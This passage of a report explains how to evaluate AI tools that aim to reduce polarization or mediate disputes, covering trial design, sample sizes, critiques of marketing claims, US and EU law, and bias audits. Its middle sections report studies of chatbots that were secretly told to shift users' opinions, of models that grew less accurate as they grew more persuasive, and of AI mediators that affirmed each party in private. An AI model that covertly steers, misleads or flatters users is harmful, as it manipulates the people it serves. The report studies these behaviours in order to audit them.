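| Users felt warmer right after | Random assignment, an active control and same-day ratings of the other group | "Straight after the chat, users rated the other party 5 points warmer than people who chatted about pets" | "Reduces polarization" |
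| Warmth toward the group lasted | The same trial, with a follow-up after at least three months | "Three months later, the difference was 2 points" | "Changes hearts for good" |
| Users behaved differently | A random comparison of something people did, at some cost, toward outgroup members they had not met | "Users were 6 percentage points more likely to choose a conversation with an opponent" | "Ends discrimination" |
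| Conflict fell | Random assignment of whole schools or communities, with incident records that the maker does not control | "Over a school year, programme schools recorded a third fewer fights between the two groups" | "Builds peace" |

Three months is a judgement call, chosen because the warmth from cross-party video calls had vanished by then, while the better doorstep conversations still had an effect.

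Each claim needs its own evidence, even when a stronger claim has already been supported. A maker may be able to show that users behave differently but not that they feel warmer toward the other group, as in the Iraqi football league.

### Choosing what to compare and measure

Many trials compare a tool with a waiting list, which is cheaper than an active control such as an equally friendly chat about something else. But people on the list get no attention and have no reason to guess what the researchers hope to find, and either difference could produce an apparent effect of the tool. The comparison also ends when people on the list get the tool, so the trial can't show whether the effect lasts.

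A buyer also needs to know whether the tool does better than an alternative that takes the same money and time. For an outgroup chatbot, that might be a page of survey figures, and for an AI mediator, a trained volunteer. A maker who hasn't run this comparison can say that the tool works, but not that AI works better than the alternative. A maker also needs separate evidence to claim that a tool is "as good as a human facilitator." A small trial that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because the confidence interval may still include a large shortfall.

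Trials should measure outcomes in both groups. In Bruneau and Saxe's Arizona experiment, surveying only the White participants would have missed that immigrants became colder after listening. Each group has to be large enough to analyse separately, which doubles the total. According to Paluck and colleagues, showing that a tool works better for one group than for the other takes roughly 16 times as many people as showing that it works at all. The difference between two subgroups' effects has four times the variance of the overall effect, so detecting it takes four times as many people, and that number quadruples again if the difference is half the size of the overall effect.

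Behaviour is harder to measure than ratings, but employers and platforms often already have records of it. Paluck and colleagues describe a trial of online diversity training at a large multinational company that tracked whom employees nominated for awards and whom they offered to mentor over coffee. In another experiment, a researcher used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke users who had directed a racist slur at others, then counted how often those users repeated it over the next two months.

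The analysis should include everyone randomly assigned to the tool, whether or not they used it. Bleske-Rechek (2025), in *Promoting Students’ Engagement in Civil Dialogue*, concludes that many students probably won't engage in civil dialogue unless they have to, though those who choose to can change their attitudes, at least in the short term. Comparing keen users with everyone else would therefore attribute to the tool differences that come from the users' keenness.

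### Small, brief studies overstate effects

Across the prejudice experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, the average effect was 0.36, or about 8 points on a feeling thermometer. But the effect was smaller in experiments with larger treatment groups. When they sorted the experiments into five bands by treatment group size, the average fell from 0.61 in the smallest band (25 people or fewer) to 0.42, 0.37, 0.34 and then 0.19 in the largest (78 or more).

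Publication bias can produce this pattern. With 25 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.19, only about one such study in ten will reach that threshold, and each of those will report at least three times the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published average will be close to the 0.61 in the smallest band.

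The effects of brief exercises also shrink in larger studies. Cheap treatments lasting under ten minutes had an average effect of 0.35, but the average among the largest experiments was 0.16. In a well-known study, imagining a pleasant meeting with an outgroup member had an effect of 0.86, but a large replication project found an effect of 0.10.

Paluck and colleagues also fitted a line to the effect sizes and extended it to predict the result of a perfectly precise study, which was no change on average. That seems too pessimistic, since the largest studies did find an effect. Paluck and colleagues also left out prejudice against political groups, so their averages don't directly apply to chatbots that play Democrats and Republicans. But a maker whose only evidence is a pilot with 25 users should expect the real effect to be much smaller than the one measured in the pilot, whatever the outgroup.

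### How many people a trial needs

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's *power*) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

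| True effect (*d*) | People per group | If 30% miss the final survey | If people deliberate in fives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 75 | 107 | 105 | 150 |
| 0.19 | 435 | 620 | 610 | 870 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 2,240 | 2,200 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 | 8,790 | 12,560 |

The top row uses the effect of a Republican chatbot on Democrats' warmth on the same day, and the bottom row uses the effect a week later. If the true lasting effect is 0.05, a trial needs more than 80 times as many people to detect it as to detect the same-day effect. The one-week follow-up was large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.18.

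The column for groups of five uses the correction from the Congolese radio experiment, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With *m* = 5 and 10% of the variation in answers lying between groups, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The multiplier grows with cluster size, and is 2.45 if a trial randomly assigns whole classes of 30 and 5% of the variation lies between classes. Paluck and colleagues add that a trial needs at least ten clusters for its margins of error to be reliable, however many people each cluster contains.

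Recruiting extra people can make up for the precision lost when users drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a tool has no effect, but 30% of its users leave before the final survey, and those who leave are 0.2 standard deviations colder toward the outgroup than the average user. The remaining 70% will be 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.09 standard deviations warmer than average. If nobody leaves the control group, the trial will show an apparent effect of 0.09, slightly more than the average effect of intergroup contact in preregistered experiments. Makers should therefore report how many people each group lost, and keep trying to survey those who quit.

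People who skip the exercise but answer the survey dilute the average effect. If 30% skip it and gain nothing, the effect falls to 70% of its size, and the trial needs about twice as many people (1/0.7²) to detect it. Dropping those who skipped from the analysis brings back the bias.

Measuring attitudes beforehand and adjusting for them multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later ratings. With a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls from 1,570 people per group to about 800. The earlier survey should hide its purpose, as the one in the Miami canvassing trial did.

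Claims about conflict need the largest trials, because serious incidents are rare. If 2% of people commit an act of intergroup violence in a year and a programme reduces that to 1.5%, detecting the change takes about 10,800 people per group, assuming each person acts independently. People in a real conflict don't act independently, so the trial would have to be larger.

### Is Perspectives a "proven tool"?

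In August 2022 the Constructive Dialogue Institute (2022), an American non-profit, announced that "73% of students showed a decrease in polarization" in a randomized trial of its online course, Perspectives, which it called a "proven tool". The course has eight half-hour lessons on topics such as moral psychology, intellectual humility and managing difficult conversations.

The announcement left out the control group's figure. The full report, *Turning Down the Heat on Campus* (Duong, Welker and Mehl, 2022), shows that 45% of students on the waiting list also became less polarized, without taking the course. People rarely give the same ratings twice, so we would expect about half to appear less polarized even if nothing had changed. The course increased the share who improved by 28 percentage points, which is still a good result but much less than 73%.

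*The Online Educational Program ‘Perspectives’ Improves Affective Polarization, Intellectual Humility, and Conflict* (Welker, Duong and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial. Three professors taught ten classes with 775 students, and the classes were randomly assigned to take the course earlier or later. Only 450 students began the second survey, and 311 remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check. The thermometer result comes from 105 students, partly because the researchers could score only those who identified as liberal or conservative. The reported statistics also seem to treat classmates' responses as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

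Welker and colleagues define polarization as the gap between a student's ratings of their own side and the other side. The gap can shrink if students become colder toward their own side, so the result doesn't show that anyone felt warmer toward opponents.

Their other trial, with 341 government finance officers, found no significant difference in polarization between the groups. Dropout was very uneven, with 110 of the 177 people assigned to the course answering the second survey but only 43 of the 164 on the waiting list. Welker and colleagues suggest that the benefits may last a month or two, but the evidence for this is this trial and a follow-up of about 5% of users in a study without random assignment.

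The evidence for a short version of the course is better. Carlson (2026) reports in *Can You Measure Constructive Dialogue?*, an article for the institute, that a large American comparison tested 25 treatments and that the short course was one of the 23 that reduced partisan animosity. Carlson also admits that until recently the evidence for brief dialogue programmes was "not as strong as their claims".

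The Constructive Dialogue Institute could fairly say, "In one trial, students who had taken the course had a smaller gap between their feelings about liberals and conservatives than students still waiting to take it. We don't yet know whether this lasts." That claim wouldn't cover the updated version, which uses AI to give students feedback on their dialogue skills, according to the institute's *Can AI Help Students Practice Difficult Conversations?*, because the published trials tested the course without this feature.

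### Does Sway moderate extreme views?

Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026), a product sheet for a student chat platform with an AI facilitator, reports three results from over 10,000 pairs of opinions from before and after a chat. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23% after one 30-minute conversation. Of those who started at an extreme, 56% became more moderate. Students were nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one.

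The last two figures are less impressive than they sound, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inward. If all three figures describe the same students, we can work out the share *e* who started at an extreme. About 0.56/5 = 11% of the others must have moved to an extreme, so 0.56*e* − 0.11(1 − *e*) = 0.23*e*, which makes *e* about a quarter. If the chat did nothing and equal numbers of students drifted in and out of the extremes, those at an extreme would still be three times as likely to move in as the others were to move out, because three times as many students started outside the extremes. Random changes would therefore produce much of the "nearly five times".

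The 23% drop is better evidence, since random drift in both directions would not reduce the share of students at the extremes. But Sway tries to pair students whose first answers disagree. This favours students who happened to answer more strongly than usual the first time, and their answers would tend to moderate anyway. Students may also have guessed how their teachers hoped their answers would change. Heterodox Academy mentions no control group that could separate these explanations from a real effect.

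The three figures also measure opinions on issues, not feelings about people. On feelings, Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that the chat improved how over 80% of students saw their classmates. This figure appears to come from asking students afterwards, which is evidence that they liked the experience, not that their feelings changed. One of Sway's developers was more careful, telling Field (2025) in *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions* that changing students' minds isn't by itself a measure of success, because they might move toward something false.

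Heterodox Academy has better support for its claim that the AI is even-handed. More than 600 politically diverse Americans read real transcripts and saw no bias toward either side. They did notice bias when researchers had deliberately added it, so the test could have revealed a problem.

Sway could easily run the missing trial. It has had over 11,000 users, and detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 3,140 people in total, or 3,450 if partners' answers correlate at 0.1. Sway could randomly assign each pair to discuss either the disputed issue or an unrelated one before answering the final survey. A third group could chat with the AI facilitator switched off, to test whether the AI adds anything.

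### Claims based on feedback or praise

*Virtual Reality Inclusion Training* is a sales page from DDI, a company that trains business leaders. Under the heading "Enter the Empathy Machine", DDI asks whether the training works and answers with a quotation from Fortune magazine about its "potential to change corporate America". Praise for a product's potential doesn't support any of the five claims. DDI also says that virtual reality can do what no other training can. To support that, it would need to compare the headset training with the same scenes on an ordinary screen. DDI could run that trial, because it already sells a screen version to customers without headsets.

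*Leveraging Virtual Reality to Enhance Diversity and Inclusion training at Google* describes virtual reality as apparently effective, based on feedback from employees who took the training. Such feedback can show that employees valued the training, but not that they treated anyone differently afterward.

Google's Jigsaw unit words its claim more carefully. *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, its account of AI-assisted discussions with over 2,500 Americans, reports that nearly 80% of participants "felt they better understood others' points of view". That claim is acceptable as long as it keeps the word "felt". To claim that participants' understanding improved, Jigsaw would have to ask them to predict other people's answers and check the predictions against the real ones.

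### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect a decision about the product.

Under the FTC's 1984 policy on advertising, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. What counts as reasonable depends on, among other things, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A company that says it has a certain level of proof must have it. The law sets no minimum sample size, but a company that writes "proven" or "a randomized trial shows" needs stronger evidence than one that writes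 "users told us they enjoyed it". Britain's advertising code also requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

The same rules apply to AI products. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it did much worse in independent tests, and Workado settled in 2025. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The trade site Everything-PR lists the targets as DoNotPay, the writing tool Rytr and three schemes selling online-shop businesses, so none concerned empathy or polarization. Companies can also face the National Advertising Division, an American industry forum that settles advertising disputes. Katten's *NAD signals increased scrutiny of AI advertising claims* describes a 2025 decision in which the division examined the technical evidence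 behind an "AI-powered" claim.

A newer proposal could affect chatbots that try to moderate people's opinions. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) published a draft policy statement on deception by companies that market AI. As Reed Smith quotes it, the FTC believes that companies are likely to deceive users if they steer an AI's outputs toward objectives users don't expect, without adequate disclosure. On that reading, a company that presents a chatbot as a neutral discussion partner but instructs it to move users toward the middle should disclose that instruction. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP, points out that policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

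In comments on the draft, Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC can't always assume what consumers take a company to be promising. When an implied meaning isn't obvious from the claim itself, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand it that way. Many readers would probably take a figure like "73% of students showed a decrease" to mean that the course caused all of the decrease, but a regulator might need a consumer survey to show that they do.

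The law may also not cover many of these makers. The FTC Act generally applies to businesses, not genuine charities. The Constructive Dialogue Institute is a non-profit, and Sway is free and runs on grants. Schools and cities can protect themselves by asking, before they adopt a tool, how many people were randomly assigned to each group, how many of them answered the last survey, and how the control group did.

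## Checks on AI tools that speak for or between groups

An AI tool can do well in a controlled trial and still misrepresent a group, push users toward one side or put them in danger. A trial that measures only average warmth toward the other group would not detect these problems, so makers need separate checks, most of which cost far less than a trial.

### Does the chatbot sound like the group?

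The chatbots that played Republicans and Democrats in the experiments described earlier were more extreme than the people they represented, and newer models have a related problem. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American survey respondents, then asked the models the same questions. The table compares the simulated answers with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

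| Feature of the answers | Simulated answers relative to real ones |
|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Share of the variation in answers that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.4 to 0.9 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, differed most from real people on all four measures, though it answered only one of the three surveys. A simulated Republican tends to follow the party line on every issue, while many real Republicans don't.

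Making a model answer more randomly adds variety, but the simulated people then contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person stable traits, such as how closely they follow politics and where they disagree with their party. Even then, the simulated public differed from real people more than two samples of real people differ from each other.

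Models also combine identities poorly. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with 15 rounds of American surveys by the Pew Research Center. Among real people, being Black and being Republican each shift opinion, and the opinions of Black Republicans reflect roughly the sum of the two shifts. In 75% to 82% of cases, the models' answers were closer to what using only one identity would produce than to what combining both would. The main model's figure was 78%, close to the 84% expected if its answers reflected only one identity. If it combined identities perfectly, chance alone would produce 40%.

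The models were especially likely to drop race and religion, the strongest influences on real opinion. That is worrying for anyone building a chatbot for an ethnic or religious conflict, although the surveys covered only the United States. Telling a model to take both identities into account did not help.

The practical check is to ask the chatbot questions from a recent survey of the group many times, then compare its answers with the survey's on the average, the spread and the main subgroups. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which compared models with data from a real deliberation event, also warns against simulating opinion without such validation. The comparison is less precise for small subgroups. One round of the Pew survey includes about thirty Black Republicans, and if half of them agree with a statement, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9 percentage points. A ten-point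 gap between the chatbot and the survey could easily be chance. A chatbot that plays a single typical member can't show the spread of opinion, but it can describe it, for example by telling users what share of the group disagrees with what it has just argued.

Members of the group an AI tool speaks for should also read its transcripts, because surveys don't measure tone. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking for their own group and others imitating a different one. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the Mexican border. These models date from 2023, but the likely cause remains, because people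 outside a group still write much of the text that mentions it.

A maker could repeat this test by mixing the chatbot's messages with messages from real members and from outsiders imitating them, then asking members which ones sound real. The reviewers should hold different political views, and they need the power to block a release.

Such a review matters most where a caricature could confirm the other side's fears. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) reports that when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, played a Palestinian judging other people's emotions, it predicted weaker emotions than when it played other nationalities, and the weakest when the person being judged was Israeli. An Israeli who talked to a chatbot with this tendency might conclude from the model's predictions alone that Palestinians don't care what Israelis feel.

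### Who moves, and in which direction?

Several tools in earlier sections changed opinions as well as feelings, sometimes by design. A government or party could use the same ability. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how much AI persuasion depends on the setting. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for their own purposes for several weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a related topic came up. Others used an ordinary version, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. A separate test on the same platform covered social media.

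| What people did | Shift toward the chatbot's side (SD) |
|---|---|
| Had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about basic income | 0.36 |
| Discussed social media, as instructed, with a chatbot secretly told to present it favourably | 0.17, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Used a chatbot for eight weeks that slipped in arguments about basic income | 0.03 |

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger from everyday chatbots. People seldom raise the relevant topic, and 40% of those assigned to the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. Dialogue tools do not have this limit. When a teacher assigns a class a chat about immigration, every student discusses it, so the social-media result is the best guide to what a hidden instruction could do in that chat.

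Actions may be more important to audit than opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to get British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A tool could therefore mobilize one side while leaving average opinion almost unchanged, and an audit would detect this only if it recorded actions.

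The maker of an AI tool should report how far each side's opinions moved compared with a control group, not just whether people became more moderate. Suppose that users on the left start at −2 on a scale from −3 to +3 and end at −1.4, while equally many on the right start at +2 and end at +1.8. The average distance from the middle fell from 2 to 1.6, which the maker could advertise as a 20% drop in polarization, but the average opinion also moved 0.2 points to the right.

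An AI tool can argue harder for one side even when its instructions treat both sides equally. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot had matching instructions to argue for the policy with some users and against it with others. Users assigned to hear arguments in favour had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the policy, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear arguments against it. When arguing against the policy, the chatbot also often began by conceding its benefits.

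One side's opinions may move more because that side started with more false beliefs, so uneven movement doesn't prove that a chatbot is biased. An auditor should therefore also check the chatbot's factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76,977 people and 19 models, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tuning a chatbot to maximize opinion change may therefore train it to mislead people.

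Users should learn the tool's aim before they start, in a sentence such as "This chatbot will argue with you and try to move you toward the middle." The same applies to AI mediators, because choosing what to optimize and how to combine opinions already reflects a view of what deliberation is for, a point *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports from a critique of the Habermas Machine. Users must also be free to refuse. Students whose grade depends on the chat can't refuse freely unless the teacher offers another activity for the same credit.

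Disclosure gives people a choice, but they can still be persuaded. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot that argued openly produced the largest shift. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that labelling a model with a national origin did not change how much it persuaded people, even though some participants seemed to see it as an agent of a rival country. Makers therefore need to audit how much their tools change users' opinions, even when every user has agreed to take part.

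### Swapping the parties

It is hard to tell whether a mediator favours one side, because each dispute happens only once. A tester can instead run the same dispute twice with the parties' identities swapped. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way on imaginary violations of international law. In one version country A attacked country B, and in the other B attacked A, with every other fact the same. The models classified the act, rated its severity or defended one of the countries. Another model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

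Across 5,600 pairs, all seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points. China and Taiwan had the highest average score (5.3), followed by Russia and Ukraine (5.2) and Israel and Palestine (4.9).

The fictional and peaceful pairs were essential because models rarely answer the same way twice. Rewording only the opening sentence also produced substantial differences, which a careless tester could have mistaken for bias. Some of the real unevenness came from models refusing to engage. In 22% of the conflict and tension pairs, one version of Qwen, a Chinese model, rejected the scenario as untrue for only one of the two countries. An AI mediator that did this would treat one party's account as untrue before drafting anything.

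Abboud and colleagues tested legal analysis in English, but their method transfers easily to mediation. A tester could take a few hundred invented disputes and swap the parties' names and religions, then who speaks first, then the language each uses. Another version could make one party's messages blunter or less grammatical without changing their content. The tester would compare whose demands reach the draft and whose claims the mediator questions. Everyday quarrels, over noise or a shared well, suit this test better than real grievances. Swapping the parties in a real grievance could produce a scenario where Palestinians run a checkpoint for Israelis, and a model may react to how implausible that is rather than to who is involved.

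Trials with people add some evidence, though little about fairness. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller in an online dispute about a basketball shirt, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator stepped in. It did not fall significantly in the other two groups. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 58% with a human and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could be due to chance.

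The buyer was always a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would treat two people equally. The emotion result is also shaky because a language model scored the emotions, and its ratings of sadness and fear hardly matched those of human raters, though its anger ratings matched moderately well. Even a reliable calming effect wouldn't show fairness, since a mediator could calm the party with the better complaint without addressing the complaint.

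The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Such suggestions may help people reach better deals, but Hale and Gratch warn that a mediator must not impose a solution and that models may take an overly Western view of disputes between cultures. A simple safeguard is to have the AI offer several options and ask each party to propose its own before anyone chooses.

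Differences in culture and style may also make it hard for an AI mediator to judge when to step in. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, gave six models simulated conversations between people from different countries and asked when a mediator should intervene. The models chose the right moment 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. These were older models, and the right answer was defined as the point where the researchers had told the simulated speakers to disagree. Still, the result is a reason to let a human decide when to intervene until a tool's maker has tested it on real conversations.

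Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, tested twelve models as mediators on 737 hostile Reddit threads. The models scored slightly lower on arguments about religion and sport than on those about games or lifestyle. Their messages were much longer than human mediators' and used a wider vocabulary, which could disadvantage people reading in a second language. But a language model awarded the scores and simulated the users' reactions, so the study doesn't show how the people in those threads would have responded.

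A mediator can also favour whichever party it is talking to. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute between flatmates by talking privately with an AI or a professional mediator. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. If an AI affirms every party in private, they may all arrive at the negotiation less willing to compromise. Telling the AI to be less validating and to challenge vague answers cut the affirmation rate to 17%, so this fault is easy to measure and at least partly fixable.

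### Protecting people in a live conflict

Organizers should let people contribute anonymously, as in the 2024 dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A Palestinian who criticizes an armed group, or an Israeli who sympathizes with Palestinians during a war, could lose a job or be attacked if the transcript leaks, whereas a student who regrets a chat about gun control loses very little.

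A transcript can identify its author even after names are removed, for example through a story about a brother killed at a particular crossroads. Organizers should keep contact details apart from transcripts, delete both on a fixed date and publish no figures for very small subgroups. They should also tell participants in advance who can read their words, including the company that runs the model and any authority that could legally demand the data. If organizers can't prevent a dangerous party from getting access, they shouldn't collect the transcripts.

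Anonymity can make objections easier to dismiss, as in the Korean experiment in which an AI passed them on. It also makes audits harder, because an auditor can't check whether a tool treats two religions equally without knowing who belongs to which. One solution is to record only a broad group label for each person, under a random code, and have an independent person outside the conflict keep the key to the codes.

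Participants need to be able to leave at any point without losing a grade, a payment or aid. They should also be able to withdraw their words, at least until the organizers merge them into a joint statement, and they need to know when that will happen. A human facilitator who speaks the participants' languages should be able to interrupt any conversation. A threat, an exposed identity or severe distress should end the session immediately, without waiting for statistics.

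Makers can use simulated participants to find obvious faults before anyone is at risk. Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues accept in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* that these have ethical benefits in sensitive settings, but warn that they can misrepresent the groups they replace. If a simulated refugee stays calm during a test, that is not evidence that a real refugee would.

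For harm that develops more slowly, organizers should write a stopping rule before they start and apply it to each group separately. A combined average could have hidden the immigrants' decline in the Arizona listening experiment. The rule also needs a comparison group, such as people who get the tool a month later.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is too strict for deciding when to pause a tool. Suppose a tool worsens one group's attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations. The table shows how often a single check would lead organizers to pause the tool if they do so when the group's attitudes are worse than its comparison group's by 1.96 standard errors (the usual threshold) or by one standard error.

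| People in that group with the tool (and the same number without) | Pause at 1.96 standard errors | Pause at 1 standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 66% |
| 200 | 52% | 84% |

The looser rule produces more false alarms. If the tool is harmless and organizers check two groups once, they will pause it about 29% of the time (1 − 0.84²), and more often if they keep checking. That rate is acceptable when a pause means a week of reading transcripts and talking to participants. Weak evidence of harm is enough reason to pause the tool and investigate, even though its maker should need strong evidence to advertise a benefit.

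### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers only some of these risks. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide to later amendments. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that secretly nudged users toward the middle on immigration, unless someone could show significant harm.

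Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever a system's risk class. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

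Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, with exceptions for light editing. For systems on the market before August, this duty began on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Organizers who publish an AI-drafted statement to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The statements from the peacebuilders' dialogues would probably qualify for that exception, since native speakers corrected them and representatives approved them.

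The Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems include AI that helps courts apply the law to facts, or does similar work in out-of-court dispute resolution, and AI meant to influence how people vote. An AI mediator that only helps neighbours draft a shared statement would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses their legal claims might.

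Article 50 does not require a maker to disclose what its chatbot is meant to achieve. Telling users "You are talking to an AI" is enough, even if the AI has instructions to change their minds. The Act also generally covers only systems offered or used in the EU, so it would not protect villagers in Uganda from a badly designed tool. But it may make audits easier within the EU, because the amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

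### Are the checks worth the delay?

The case for introducing these tools quickly is that many people now get no help. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversations with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. An imperfect AI that prepares people might be better than nothing, especially if it gives a report to a human mediator, as theirs does.

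Most of the checks take little effort, however. Software can run a swap test overnight and repeat it whenever the maker changes the underlying model. Disclosing the aim takes one sentence. Comparing a chatbot with a survey takes a few days if the survey exists, as it usually does for American parties. There is often no such survey for groups at war, and a maker who can't find or pay for one should let real members speak for themselves instead of simulating them.

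Human facilitators are the largest continuing expense. If one person earning $40 an hour can watch ten half-hour conversations at once, supervision costs $2 per conversation, or $28,000 for 14,000 conversations. The wage and workload are invented. That total is a small part of most peace programmes' budgets but too much for a free classroom tool, which could have software flag the few conversations that need a person.

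Waiting also does users little harm when the benefit is small. For example, a month's delay in launching an outgroup chatbot matters little because little warmth remains a week after a chat. Delay matters more when negotiators need the public's views before a ceasefire deadline. In that case, organizers could replace the survey comparison with a day's review by members of each side, but they should keep anonymity, the right to withdraw and a facilitator who can stop the session.
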